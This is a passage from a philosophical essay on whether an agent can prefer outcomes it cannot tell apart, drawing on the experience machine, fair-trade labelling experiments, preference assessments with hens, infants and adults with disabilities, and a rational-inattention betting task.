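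A dog could conceivably give some evidence that it wanted more than the smell, for example by bringing each bone to its owner, waiting for a nod, and abandoning the ones she shook her head at even though they smelled right. It might only want her approval, though, so the owner would have to find out whether it still checked when she could neither reward nor scold it. Without such behaviour, the rule that preferences should be described no more finely than the agent can tell the options apart seems right for creatures that don't speak.

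An observer needs different evidence for people who can speak. He learns almost nothing about whether the woman wants an elm by testing whether she can recognise one. He should instead tell her that the tree in her garden is a beech and see whether she asks for a refund.

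## Preferences about differences nobody will notice: forgeries, hidden betrayals and fair-trade coffee

The woman who ordered an elm may one day learn that her tree is a beech, but people also care about differences that they expect nobody ever to discover. For example, a collector might prefer a painting by Vermeer to a copy so good that nobody will ever tell the two apart.

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out in the 1960s that someone who can't see a difference today may learn to see it. Han van Meegeren's fake Vermeers fooled leading experts in the 1930s, but they look clumsy to many people now. A collector who worries about this wants the original because of what she or others may notice later. But many collectors would want the original even if they were sure nobody would ever see a difference, because Vermeer painted it.

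Hidden betrayal is a more familiar example. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes the philosopher Shelly Kagan's case of a businessman who is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In another version of his life, they are all deceiving him for their own gain, but his experiences are the same. Most people would not want the second life, even though they would enjoy it just as much.

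The argument against the constitutive requirement goes as follows:

1. The businessman's experiences are the same in both lives, so no experience could tell him which one he is living.
2. He prefers the life in which his family loves him.
3. So someone can prefer one outcome to another without being able to tell them apart by experience.

Philosophers usually use such cases to argue against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. That argument needs the businessman's preference to be evidence of what is good for him. But the constitutive requirement is a claim about which preferences people can have, so a single preference of this kind would refute it, even a foolish one.

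A defender of the requirement can answer that the businessman does tell the two lives apart, though not by experience. Or she can deny the second step and say that what he really wants is to believe that his family loves him.

### Telling outcomes apart by description

When the collector chooses, she thinks of one canvas as the one Vermeer painted and the other as the copy. She distinguishes them by description, with a dealer's help, just as the colour-blind man at the fruit stall distinguishes his options by description with someone else's help.

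This reply treats two abilities as one. The collector can think of the two outcomes as different, and she can also get the one she wants, provided the dealer's papers are right. If he has mixed them up, she will buy the copy without realising it. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, explain that economists classify a product's attributes by whether and when shoppers can check them. Shoppers can check "search" attributes, such as colour, before they buy, and "experience" attributes, such as taste, afterwards. They can never check "credence" attributes, such as how a farm treats its workers, by examining or using the product. A label from a trustworthy inspector in effect turns a credence attribute into a search attribute, because the shopper can read it in the shop. No inspector certifies a family's loyalty, so the businessman can think of the two lives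 as different but can't find out which one he has.

If the constitutive requirement is that he be able to find out, his preference refutes it. He easily meets a weaker version, which requires only that he think of the lives as different. The weaker version still rules out some preferences. For example, a shopper who has never heard of fair trade has no preference for certified coffee over otherwise identical coffee, though she may form one soon after hearing about it.

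The weak version also makes it easier to be indifferent. A convinced hedonist can compare the businessman's two lives and judge them exactly equal, which is a real ranking even though no experience could ever distinguish them. Similarly, the woman who tastes no difference between colas A and B can rank them as equal once somebody tells her there are two.

But people can mistake one outcome for two. A patient may prefer an operation described as having a 90% survival rate to the same operation described as killing 10% of patients. An observer who relied only on her descriptions would conclude that she prefers the operation to itself.

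### Preferences that no choice could express

People can describe their options as finely as they like, so they can also have preferences that no choice could reveal. The philosopher John Broome worried about this in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) reconstructs his argument about a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to going to Rome, and going to Rome to mountaineering. But when offered a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, so his preferences seem circular.

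Maurice explains that staying at home would make him look like a coward if he had turned down the mountains, but not if he had turned down Rome. He therefore counts these as different outcomes, and his ranking, from best to worst, is:

1. home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, having turned down mountaineering

Maurice's preferences are no longer circular. But this ranking implies that he prefers the first way of staying at home to the last, and nobody could ever offer him that choice, because the first is available only when the alternative is Rome and the last only when the alternative is mountaineering. Hidden betrayal is different because a drug could make the choice possible, which no drug could do for Maurice. Asking the businessman to choose between love and secret deceit would give away the secret, but the drug would make him forget the conversation.

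If a preference is a disposition to choose, it's hard to see what could make it true that Maurice has this one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a kind of judgement. On that view, Maurice has the preference if he judges that staying at home is worse when it makes him look like a coward.

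To find out whether he does, the philosopher James Dreier proposed asking Maurice to choose between imaginary options, such as mountaineering and staying at home after being offered Rome. If he would choose the second, his apparently circular preferences make sense. Mamou replies that this test can give the wrong answer. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for a different reason. She loves both skiing and Rome, but she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. Her choices seem as reasonable as his, but she fails Dreier's test because she would rather go skiing than stay at home, whatever else she had turned down.

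We can't tell Maurice from Mauricette by the three real choices, although the two rank the imaginary outcomes differently. Other real choices might show the difference. For example, if each could turn down the mountains without anyone hearing about it, Maurice might stay at home, while Mauricette would still go skiing.

Broome's own concern was rationality. If people may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, the rule that preferences must be transitive excludes nothing, because any circular preferences can be redescribed so that they are no longer circular. He suggested two ways to prevent this. One is to count outcomes as different only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The other is to allow any distinction but require people to be indifferent when the difference gives them no reason to prefer either.

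Anyone who attributes preferences faces a similar problem in deciding which outcomes to count as separate. An observer who counted each trial as a separate outcome could agree with Rothbard that the woman who took each cola ten times had 20 strict preferences. He can reject this without a theory of which preferences are rational, because nothing suggests that she cares which trial it is. The economist Amartya Sen described a guest who prefers a big apple to an orange and an orange to a small apple, but takes the small apple when the only alternative is the big one, because his host will get whatever he leaves. By contrast with the cola trials, we readily accept that "the small apple, leaving the big one for my host" is a separate outcome for him, since polite people behave like this in many other situations. So if thinking of two outcomes as different is enough for a preference between them,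 an observer needs evidence of how the agent thinks of her options, which a taste test won't provide.

### Refusing the experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves them back. In his 1989 version, they would plug in for life and not remember doing so. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would have to stay outside to help others. Many people are put off because none of it would be real, even though they would never notice that. The example isn't a pure case of an unnoticeable difference, however, because life in the machine would feel better than ordinary life.

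Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked 79 first-year students Nozick's question, and 66 preferred reality. He used the 1974 version, in which people plug in for two years at a time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that about a third of the students who refused had rejected the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down, and that 9% gave answers like "it would be depressing to come out every two years". Both groups were thinking about experiences they might have, so their answers are not evidence of a preference about something unnoticeable. Roughly half of all the students refused for other reasons or without giving a clear one.

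Some people said they couldn't plug in to Nozick's experience machine because of their responsibilities to others. In a survey by Guido Löhr, one philosopher answered, "I cannot ignore my husband and son". Researchers usually treat such answers as mistakes, because Nozick's question is about what would be good for the person plugging in. But they are some of the best evidence against the constitutive requirement. This philosopher prefers not to leave her family, even though she wouldn't know she had left them once she was inside.

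Other experiments suggest that many people refuse the machine because they want to keep the life they already have. In work reported by The Chronicle of Higher Education, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and could now unplug.

| What the students learned about their real life | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
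| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

De Brigard concludes that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is virtual. Psychologists call an irrational preference for the way things are "status quo bias". In a more recent chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion as a possible factor and points out that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

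The prison result shows very little, since even someone who valued reality highly might not want to spend her life in a cell to get it. The group was also small, with three of 24 people choosing reality. The Monaco result is more interesting, but Basil Smith, another philosopher, objected that De Brigard's question treats relationships differently from Nozick's, because someone who unplugs in De Brigard's story leaves behind everyone she knows. Weijers accepts that this may have made status quo bias look much stronger than it is.

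In his own experiments, Weijers tried to reduce the bias by asking students to decide for a stranger called Boris. In one version, Boris had already spent half of his life in a machine, so neither choice would just continue the life he was used to. In a 2011 round, 75 of 124 students (60%) thought that this Boris should connect, compared with 45 of 93 (48%) when the story left out his time in the machine. A gap at least that large in that direction would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Familiarity probably matters, but students were almost evenly divided even when the story didn't offset it by giving Boris a past in the machine.

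Status quo bias weakens the argument from these answers to the value of reality, but it does less to defend the constitutive requirement. A woman who refuses the machine because she is attached to her present life still wants to keep something whose loss she would never notice. The bias would support the requirement more if people were leaving things as they were without ranking them, like the taster who always takes the left-hand cup. De Brigard's reversal, which asks people to imagine that they are already in the machine, shows that some do stay wherever the story puts them. But a tendency to stay put can't explain why about half of the students who were told nothing about their real lives chose to leave a familiar life for an unknown one. Some may have been curious or hoped for something better, and the rest apparently wanted the real life because it was real.

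Later versions of the story make the two lives feel exactly the same. Richard Rowland asked people which of two equally pleasant lives a stranger should choose, and more than 90% picked the one in touch with reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this result little weight because people weren't given the option of saying the lives were equally good. It also notes that even someone who is almost certain that only pleasure matters should take the real life, because it is just as pleasant and there is a small chance that it's better.

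Both points matter in the debate about hedonism, but they don't remove the counterexample. Someone who picks the real life because there is a 1% chance that it's better still has a preference for it. And having to pick one life doesn't explain why nine out of ten people picked the same one. A more serious worry is that the only stated difference between the lives was that one was real, which may have made the expected answer obvious. Rowland could have tested this by letting people call the lives equal and asking those who didn't how much pleasure they would give up for the real one.

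### A label on a coffee bin

Surveys about imaginary machines reveal only what people say, but Hainmueller and colleagues studied what shoppers do when they have to pay. Fair Trade certification guarantees farmers a minimum price and bans forced and child labour, neither of which anyone can taste in a cup of coffee. In a 2006 survey, over 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for Fair Trade coffee.

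The experiment took place in 26 stores of a grocery chain in New England in 2008 and 2009. It used the two best-selling certified coffees, a French roast at $11.99 a pound and a blend at $10.99, which the stores sold from self-service bins. The researchers first removed existing references to Fair Trade from the bins. For four weeks, half of the stores put a Fair Trade label on the bins, and the others used a label of the same size and colour that showed only the brand name. The stores then swapped labels for another four weeks.

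The Fair Trade label raised sales of the two coffees by about 10%, with estimates of 13% for the blend and 8% for the French roast, though the second was less certain. The coffee in the bins was the same under either label, so its taste can't explain the increase. Sales were stable when stores first put up the brand-name label, which suggests that the Fair Trade label attracted shoppers, not that the other label put them off.

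In a second experiment, the stores raised the price of both coffees by a dollar and put up a label that read "A Fair Price to Support Fair Trade!" The comparison stores kept the old prices and used a label with a request to support Fair Trade.

| | French roast | Blend |
|---|---|---|
| Price increase | 8% | 9% |
| Change in sales | Up 2% | Down about 30% |
| Likely change without the label, from past sales | Down about 30% | Down about 35% |

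The last row is a rough calculation from the chain's records, in which a 1% change in a coffee's price usually changed its sales by about 4% in the opposite direction. French roast buyers seem to have been willing to pay for certification, but most buyers of the blend weren't, and some of them apparently switched to the only other bulk coffee still priced at $10.99.

The result for the French roast is less precise than it looks, because the data also fit a fall in sales of up to about 13%. No store raised the price without the Fair Trade message, so the comparison comes from earlier promotions, when the chain cut prices and shoppers may have stocked up. Hainmueller and colleagues doubt that stocking up matters much, since coffee is expensive and soon loses its flavour. Even so, the evidence that shoppers responded to the label is stronger than the evidence that they would pay a dollar for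 what it stood for.

### Wanting farmers to be paid, or wanting to think so

Sales figures can't show why shoppers chose the labelled coffee, and Hainmueller and colleagues say they didn't design their tests to find out. Some shoppers may have taken the label as a sign of better coffee, in which case they wanted better taste and were wrong about which coffee had it. Others may have wanted to feel generous, or to think of themselves as people who buy ethical coffee. Economists who model these markets often assume that buyers get such a "warm glow".

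If the shopper only wants to feel generous, she is not a counterexample to the constitutive requirement, because she can easily tell whether she feels generous. The same is true of the businessman if he only wants to believe that his family loves him, and of the collector if she only wants to think of herself as owning a Vermeer.

The shopper would be just as happy if the certificate were a fraud, as long as she didn't know. People sometimes conclude that she wants only the pleasant belief, but that doesn't follow. Suppose a journalist exposes the fraud. If the shopper had wanted only the belief, she should resent the journalist, who took it away, more than the company, which had supplied it for years. Most shoppers would be angry with the company.

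A cleaner test would make her choose between the fact and the belief. Suppose she could take a pill that would make her forget the choice, and had these two offers:

| | Do the farmers get the money? | What will she believe afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Offer 1 | Yes | That they didn't |
| Offer 2 | No | That they did |

Someone who cares about the farmers takes the first offer, and someone who cares only about the belief takes the second. Nozick's experience machine is a version of the second offer with far more pleasure. The philosopher who wouldn't leave her husband and son turned the machine down, but her choice was hypothetical.

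No such pill exists, but a company that sells coffee by subscription could run a rough version of the test. It would tell customers that some exporters may be keeping the money meant for farmers, then offer them one of two services for an extra 50 cents a bag. The company could inspect every shipment and replace any that failed, without ever telling customers what it found. Or it could inspect nothing and send them a monthly letter with photographs of farmers who had received the money. The inspections would help the farmers more, although the letter would make customers feel better.

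If many customers chose the inspections, a sceptic could still say that they did so to feel proud of making the less selfish choice, and some of them might have. But it would be odd to feel proud of that choice without thinking that it matters whether the farmers get paid, and a customer who thinks that probably has at least a weak preference about the farmers themselves.

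## Preference tests for animals, infants and people who do not speak

Someone testing the preferences of hens, babies or adults who don't speak has to show the options rather than explain them, and can't ask afterwards whether the subject understood them.

*Evaluation of Mixed Multiple- and Paired-Stimulus preference Assessments with Adults* (Thiessen, 2009) describes the usual procedure for adults with severe developmental disabilities, which limit learning and often speech from childhood. The tester puts two foods on a table, asks the person to choose one, and records as her choice whichever she touches or points to within eight seconds. She eats it before the next trial. If she chooses neither, the tester records "no selection", so the choice is not strictly forced. Each food is paired with every other food twice, once on each side, which makes 56 trials for eight foods. Researchers typically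 call a food preferred if the person chooses it in at least 80% of the trials in which it appears.

Tests for animals work in much the same way. In *Efficacy of Edible and Leisure Reinforcers with Domestic Dogs*, the experimenter squats with a toy in each hand, shakes both a little, and lets the dog play for about ten seconds with the one it approaches. In early tests for people who don't speak, experimenters showed one item at a time and counted how often the person touched it. According to *Assessing Preferences for Animals in Children with Autism*, forced choice, where the person picks between items, was better at predicting what people would work for. That makes sense, because someone who reaches for everything would seem to like everything equally in the older test.

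Suppose a woman took each of the eight foods on half of its trials. As with the two colas, she may like them equally, be unable to tell them apart, or always take whichever is on the left. Switching sides after every trial would give roughly the same result.

### Choosing by side

*An operant-based touchscreen morph discrimination task does not detect age-related mnemonic similarity*, a study of rats, measures side bias by dividing the difference between the number of left and right choices by the total number of choices. A rat that always goes left scores 1, and one that goes each way equally often scores 0. A rat that strictly alternates sides also scores 0, although it may be ignoring the options just as completely, so the experimenter should also check the order of the choices.

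Side biases can appear even in careful experiments. Newborn chicks in *Sensitivity to the role of an animated agent from observed interactions* spent on average 56% of their time by the right-hand stimulus, although the researchers had designed the experiment to avoid a side bias. Such a bias is sometimes a sign that the subject has no better basis for choosing. In *A cognitive approach to better understand foraging strategies*, hens went to the right-hand container more often when they couldn't see from the start where the food was, but had no side bias when they could. The rat researchers cite earlier studies in which old rats were more likely to choose by side when two objects looked similar, though their own rats did not do this.

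Choosing the same position every time can also mean that the subject has no reason to choose differently. In *Component analysis of a self-monitoring intervention for increasing task engagement*, a participant called Bob chose among chairs with coloured cards on their backs. While the cards made no difference to what happened next, he took the middle chair on every trial. Once each card led to a different treatment, he tried them all, and after trial 15 he consistently picked the same card. He could evidently tell the cards apart by then, and nothing suggests that he couldn't before, but the first stage alone would not have shown whether he could.

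Some researchers check for side bias before they start. *Light wavelength and pulsing frequency affect avoidance responses of Canada geese* describes a check in which 23 geese entered the test arena three times each with the lights on both sides switched off. The researchers found no significant bias and concluded that the arena was fair. Their figures suggest that a typical goose went right about 41% of the time, but they also fit any rate from about 30% to 54%. The geese could therefore have had quite a strong bias to the left that the check failed to detect.

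A side bias makes real preferences look weaker even when the tester swaps the sides. If a man chooses by side on half the trials and takes his favourite food on the rest, he gets his favourite 75% of the time and misses the 80% criterion.

### Hens on wire floors

In 1965 the Brambell Committee, a British government committee on farm animals, recommended against fine hexagonal mesh for the floors of hens' cages because it thought the mesh would be uncomfortable. A few years later Barry Hughes and A. J. Black let hens choose between floors, and the hens preferred the fine mesh to the heavier wire the committee had favoured. That preference was itself evidence that the hens could tell the floors apart.

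An even split would have been much harder to interpret. The hens might have found both floors equally comfortable, or settled wherever they were closest to food or other hens. The layout matters too. A hen can feel the difference between two floors by standing on each in turn, but at a fork in a passage she has to remember which way leads to which floor. If she can't, her choices at the fork don't show how the floors feel to her.

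Habit can also produce a clear but misleading result. In the 1970s the biologist Marian Dawkins gave hens a choice between a cage and an outdoor run. Hens that had lived in cages tended to choose the cage at first, but came to choose the run after some experience of it. They could presumably tell the two apart on the first day, but they lacked experience of the run, which a difference test wouldn't have revealed.

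David Fraser and Lindsay Matthews, who reviewed this kind of research in 1997, warned that an animal's choices may be a poor guide to its welfare if they go beyond its senses, understanding or emotional capacities, or if it has to weigh short-term against long-term benefits. Their warning is a version of the evidential requirement, and it applies to clear preferences as well as even splits. Suppose a hen reliably chooses one of two feeds, and the feed she rejects would give her stronger bones in a year. She can tell the feeds apart by taste, so we can say she prefers the taste of the first. But she can't detect their different effects on her bones, so her choice isn't evidence that she prefers weaker bones.

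### Objects, pictures and spoken words

Researchers who work with disabled adults have measured discrimination separately, before testing preferences. They use the Assessment of Basic Learning Abilities (ABLA), in which a tester tries to teach a person a few sorting tasks with a yellow can and a red box. *Concordance between Choice Presentation Modes and Discrimination Skills of People* (Michalyshyn, Lee and colleagues, 2016) describes the three tasks relevant here, in which the can and the box change places at random.

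| Level | What the person has to do | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Put a piece of foam in the yellow can | Telling two objects apart by sight |
| 4 | Put a yellow cylinder in the can, or a red cube in the box | Matching one object to another |
| 6 | Put the foam in whichever container the tester names | Connecting a spoken name with an object |

A person passes a level by getting eight trials in a row right, and fails after eight errors in total. Someone who guessed on every trial would pass about 3% of the time. Always choosing the left-hand container doesn't work either, because the correct container keeps moving.

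Conyers, Doole and colleagues (2002) asked whether these levels predict which kind of preference test a person can use. Yu and Martin (2003), two members of the team, describe the experiment in *Tangibles, Pictures, and Verbal Descriptions*. It involved nine adults, three at each level. The researchers first used real food to find one food each person liked a lot and one they liked much less. They then offered the same two foods as real food, large colour photographs and spoken names, alternating between the three formats.

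| Highest level passed | Real food | Photographs | Spoken names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Consistent choice | No consistent choice | No consistent choice |
| 4 | Consistent choice | Consistent choice | No consistent choice |
| 6 | Consistent choice | Consistent choice | Consistent choice |

The results were similar with non-food items, though some people chose a little less consistently. The ABLA levels predicted with 94% accuracy whether a person would choose consistently, or 51 correct predictions out of 54 if each combination of person, format and type of item counts as one prediction. Always predicting consistent choice would have been right about two-thirds of the time, so using the levels made the predictions considerably more accurate.

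This is the most direct evidence on whether an even split shows indifference. The three people at Level 3 chose their favourite food on more than 80% of trials when the food itself was in front of them, but not when they were shown photographs instead. Their preferences are very unlikely to have changed with the way the food was presented, so a tester who used only photographs would have missed those preferences.

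The people at Level 3 may well have been able to tell the two photographs apart, but they seem not to have connected each photograph with the food it shows. A picture test therefore requires the person to know what each picture stands for, which a difference test would not measure. A spoken test requires the same understanding of words.

Other researchers repeated the experiment with mixed results. Yu and Martin report that they and Lisa Schwartzman found the same pattern in six adults. De Vries, Yu and colleagues (2005) used leisure activities in *Predicting the Relative Efficacy of Verbal, Pictorial, and Tangible Stimuli*, and eight of nine people chose their preferred activity when the format matched their skills. But in *The Assessment of Basic Learning Abilities (ABLA) test predicts the relative efficacy*, Reyer and Sturmey (2006) offered nine adults a choice of work tasks, and the test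 predicted consistent choice for only five.

There is some reason for caution because all of these studies are small, and Yu and Martin worked on every one except the last, which had the weakest result. Another possible explanation is that people care less about which job they do than about which snack they get. The study with Schwartzman found that, within each format, people chose more consistently when they liked the items more. So inconsistent choices can come from a weak preference as well as from trouble with the format, and the two can be hard to separate when both options are rather dull.

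### Teaching people to use pictures

If people fail picture tests because they can't connect pictures with objects, teaching them to do so should allow the tests to detect their preferences. Nguyen, Yu and colleagues (2009), in *Teaching Object-Picture Matching to Improve Concordance between Object and Picture Preferences*, tried this with a nine-year-old boy and two men of 34, none of whom spoke. All three could already match an object to an identical object, so the training started there. The researchers then slid a photograph under each object and gradually took the objects away. For example, four toy cars on a photograph of four toy cars became three, two, one and then none. The researchers repeated the preference tests after each task and never used the test items in training.

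Each preference test had 16 trials with objects and 16 with pictures, and each trial paired one of the person's original favourites with something he liked less. The table shows how often he took the favourite.

| | Objects, before training | Pictures, before training | Objects, final test | Pictures, final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy with autism | 94% | 44% | 6% | 13% |
| Man with profound disabilities | 88% | 56% | 88% | 81% |
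| Man with autism | 94% | 50% | Much as before | Much as before |

Before training, all three chose almost evenly between pictures of things, even though they liked some of those things much more than others. The second participant's choices with pictures later came close to his choices with objects. The boy's final scores are even more informative, because his tastes had changed. By then he wanted the pretzels and Tic Tacs he had once passed over, and he chose them both as pictures and as objects. Someone picking pictures at random would produce a split as lopsided as his only about once in 240 tests.

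It's less clear that the training caused the improvement. The boy needed 579 trials to master the second task. Someone guessing between two pictures needs 510 trials on average to get eight right in a row, so he may have passed by chance, as Nguyen and colleagues recognise. He never mastered the third task. They also point out that repeating the preference tests may have helped. In those tests, the boy received the item shown in the picture he chose, so he could have learned gradually which picture produced pretzels. The third participant mastered two tasks but still chose evenly between pictures, even after extra training in matching pictures to objects.

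This uncertainty matters to anyone who wants to teach picture matching, but it matters less for interpreting the early tests. Until the boy understood the pictures, his choices between them were not evidence of his tastes, regardless of how he later came to understand them.

These findings don't count against the constitutive requirement, unless it means that an agent must be able to tell the options apart in every format, because these people could tell their favourite snacks from the others when the snacks were in front of them. The studies support the evidential requirement, mainly for claims of indifference.

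### When a failed test becomes "no preference"

Suppose a carer asks a woman at Level 3 every evening whether she wants juice or milk, without showing her either. She repeats the first word on some evenings and the second on others. The carer concludes in good faith that she doesn't mind, and from then on pours whatever is open. The woman may strongly prefer juice, but she no longer gets to choose, and nothing afterwards is likely to reveal the mistake.

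Michalyshyn and colleagues asked 20 care workers at an agency in Manitoba how they offered choices to 43 clients. For clients at Level 3, staff estimated that they showed the actual objects about 80% of the time and only described the options 13% of the time. One staff member never offered the client a choice. For clients at Level 4, who can generally use objects or pictures but not words alone, staff offered about 19% of choices only in speech. Care in general is probably worse than these figures suggest, because the staff were estimating their own behaviour in a survey that wasn't anonymous, and they had known their clients for ten years on average.

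Michalyshyn and colleagues argue that people with disabilities deserve choices in whatever form best lets them show their preferences. On this view, a carer whose client picks each drink equally often should first try another format rather than take the result as permission to decide for her. The carer should presume that the client has preferences about what she drinks, but not that she understood the question, whereas a greengrocer who takes an order for a red apple may presume that his customer can tell red apples from others.

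A carer can still find evidence that the woman really doesn't mind which option she gets. She can offer her a known favourite beside something she dislikes, in the same format as the new pair. If the woman reliably takes the favourite but splits evenly between two brands of juice, the format works for her, and it becomes reasonable to think that either juice will do. She may still be unable to taste the difference, but then she loses nothing when the carer picks one, unless the juices differ in some other way that matters to her.

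Offering many options at once can also hide a preference. Thiessen describes a study of nine adults who chose among six foods, sometimes in pairs and sometimes with all six on the table. With all six on the table, four of them failed to pick out the food that had come first in the paired test. They generally took it more often as fewer other foods remained, which suggests that they had difficulty taking in six at once. Thiessen herself also checked results without relying on choice, by giving people their top-ranked food for pressing a switch and seeing whether they pressed more.

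Advice to practitioners now includes testing first whether clients can tell the options apart. Behaviorist Book Club, a training site for behaviour analysts, draws on a systematic review of preference tests with pictures, words and video, and tells readers to check whether a client can match photographs to objects before using a picture test. *A Component-Based Leisure Activity Assessment for Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorder* warns that even tests with real objects may record a preference for one side of the room rather than for the activity there.

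### What infants look at

Infant researchers use preferences to find out whether babies can tell two things apart. In the late 1950s the American psychologist Robert Fantz began placing babies beneath pairs of patterns and watching the reflections in their eyes to time how long they looked at each. Babies tended to look longer at bold patterns than at plain surfaces. If a baby looks longer at stripes than at a grey card of the same brightness, whichever side the stripes are on, she must be able to see the stripes. The researcher can then use narrower and narrower stripes to estimate how sharp her eyesight is.

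Equal looking does not show whether a baby can tell two objects apart. She may see the difference between a red ball and a green ball but find them equally interesting. Researchers can test this by showing her the red ball until she loses interest, and then showing both. If she now looks longer at the green one, she can tell them apart. This method resembles placing the coin beside the cup of cola, but it can also reveal discrimination, because it changes her interest in only one of the two balls.

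In the 1970s another American psychologist, Davida Teller, developed a version in which an adult makes the forced choice. The adult watches the baby without seeing the stripes and has to say which side they are on. If she is right on 15 of 20 trials, the baby is probably responding to the stripes, since an observer who was only guessing would do that well about 2% of the time. A baby who always looks left gives her no useful clue, because the stripes switch sides at random between trials. A baby who consistently looks away from the stripes helps her as much as one who stares at them.

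In that last case, "preference" need only mean looking longer. A baby who looks longer at stripes may not like them better or rank them above anything, just as people stare at car crashes without liking them. Infant researchers therefore don't need the constitutive requirement to infer that she can see the stripes, since that follows from the definition of discrimination.

Testers need to be careful when someone responds the same way to both options. A tired baby with excellent eyesight may look at neither card for long. A doctor who took that as a sign of poor vision would be wrongly assuming that the baby would look at anything she could see, and should test her again after a nap. The carer makes the opposite mistake by assuming that the woman understood the options and concluding that she doesn't mind which she gets.

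## Choosers who see imperfectly: a counting task and the rating of AI answers

When a woman picks juice on half of the evenings, her carer has no right answer to check her choices against, but in some laboratory tasks the experimenter does. If a bet on red wins money only when most of the balls on a screen are red, the experimenter can compare each bet with the screen and measure how well the subject tells mostly red screens from the others. The experimenter can then work out what the bets show about whether the subject wants the money.

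### Betting on red or blue

Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, showed screens of 100 balls to 46 students in New York. Each screen had either 49 or 51 red balls, and the rest were blue. The students knew that the two kinds of screen were equally likely and bet on which one they were seeing. A correct bet was worth $2, $10, $20 or $30, with 50 screens at each stake, and a wrong bet was worth nothing. At the end, the experimenters picked one of the 200 bets at random and paid it out.

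There was no time limit, so a student who counted the balls could have won every time. Dean and Neligh (2017) used the same kind of screen in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* and reported that very few people counted.

Caplin and Dean recorded separately how often the students bet red when there was more red on the screen and when there was more blue. An ordinary tally would show only how often each student bet red overall. Economists call the separate record state-dependent choice data, where the "state" is the fact that decides which action pays. Over all four stakes, the students bet red on 62% of the mostly red screens and 25% of the mostly blue ones, so they evidently could tell the screens apart to some extent but still missed much of the difference.

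### No improving action switches

The experimenter can't observe what impression a screen made on a student. But he can check whether she would have done better by replacing one action with another every time she took it, for example by betting blue whenever she in fact bet red. If she wants the money and makes sensible use of whatever she saw, no such replacement can help her, since she could have made it herself. Caplin and Martin (2011), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, call this condition "no improving action switches". In symbols, for every action a that she takes and every alternative b,

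Σ μ(ω) P(a|ω) [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)] ≥ 0.

The sum runs over the possible states ω. Here μ(ω) is the probability of state ω, P(a|ω) is how often she takes action a in that state, and u(a, ω) is how much she values the result.

For the balls, both states have probability ½. Let w be the value she places on winning and l the value she places on losing. Comparing her red bets with blue ones, and dropping the common factor of ½, gives

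(w − l) × [P(bets red | more red) − P(bets red | more blue)] ≥ 0.

Her blue bets give the same inequality. The first factor is how much more she values winning than losing, and the second is how differently she responds to the two kinds of screen. If the second factor is positive, she can't prefer losing, and if it is negative, she can't prefer winning. If it is zero, the inequality holds whichever she prefers.

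### Ada, Bea and Cleo

Suppose three people play this game with both kinds of screen equally likely.

| | Bets red when more red | Bets red when more blue | Wins | Would win by reversing every bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 70% | 40% | 65% | 35% |
| Bea | 30% | 60% | 35% | 65% |
| Cleo | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Ada sees a little and wants the prize. Her red bets are right 64% of the time and her blue bets 67%, so she would lose money by switching either kind of bet to the other color.

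Bea sees as much as Ada, because someone who saw nothing would win about half the time, and Bea wins much less than that. If she wanted the prize, she could nearly double her winnings by reversing every bet. So either she wants to lose, as people sometimes do when they play against a small child, or she wants to win and has misunderstood which button is which. Caplin and Martin exclude the second possibility by assuming that people know what their actions tend to lead to, given what they have seen. They think this assumption is easiest to justify for people who have learned from experience, and someone who has watched herself lose 65 bets out of 100 would probably have checked the buttons.

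We can't tell what Cleo wants from her bets, because they would be the same whether she wanted to win the prize, wanted to lose or didn't care. She presumably does want $30, but we would be inferring that from what we know about people in general. Eleven of Caplin and Dean's students in New York, about a quarter, were in roughly her position. Their bets did not differ significantly between the two kinds of screen, but that is no reason to conclude that they were indifferent to money.

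So in this task, we can identify a chooser's preference because we have evidence that she can tell the kinds of screen apart. Even a weak ability to do so is enough. With 50 screens of each kind, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as Ada's or Bea's less than 1% of the time.

A strong habit doesn't hide the preference either, as long as the person can still partly tell the screens apart. Caplin and Martin give an example that amounts to someone who bets red on 90% of the mostly red screens and 70% of the mostly blue ones. Her red bets are right 56% of the time and her blue bets 75% of the time, so she would win less often if she switched either kind of bet. Her choices therefore fit a preference for winning, and her errors on most of the mostly blue screens don't show that she wants to lose when there is more blue.

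None of this supports the constitutive requirement. Cleo can easily tell $30 from nothing, and may care about it a great deal. She just can't tell which bet will win it. On any given screen she may well be indifferent between the two bets, since each gives her an even chance, but it doesn't follow that she is indifferent about winning.

### When one colour is more likely

An experimenter could learn what Cleo wants by changing the odds. Suppose he makes 80% of the screens mostly red and tells her so. If she can't tell the screens apart, she should bet red every time if she wants the prize, and blue every time if she wants to lose. Her bets can therefore reveal her preference even though all the screens look the same to her. She still has to tell the two bets apart, but she can do that from the odds she was given. The experimenter should then reverse the odds, in case she just likes red.

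With these odds, the experimenter doesn't need to record which screens she bet on. If she wants to win, she will bet blue only when she thinks the screen is at least as likely to be mostly blue as mostly red. So at least half of the screens on which she bets blue should be mostly blue. Since only 20% of all screens are, she can't bet blue on more than 40% of them. By the same reasoning, if she wants to lose, she can't bet red on more than 40%. Betting red half the time fits neither goal, so it suggests that she doesn't care or isn't using the odds.

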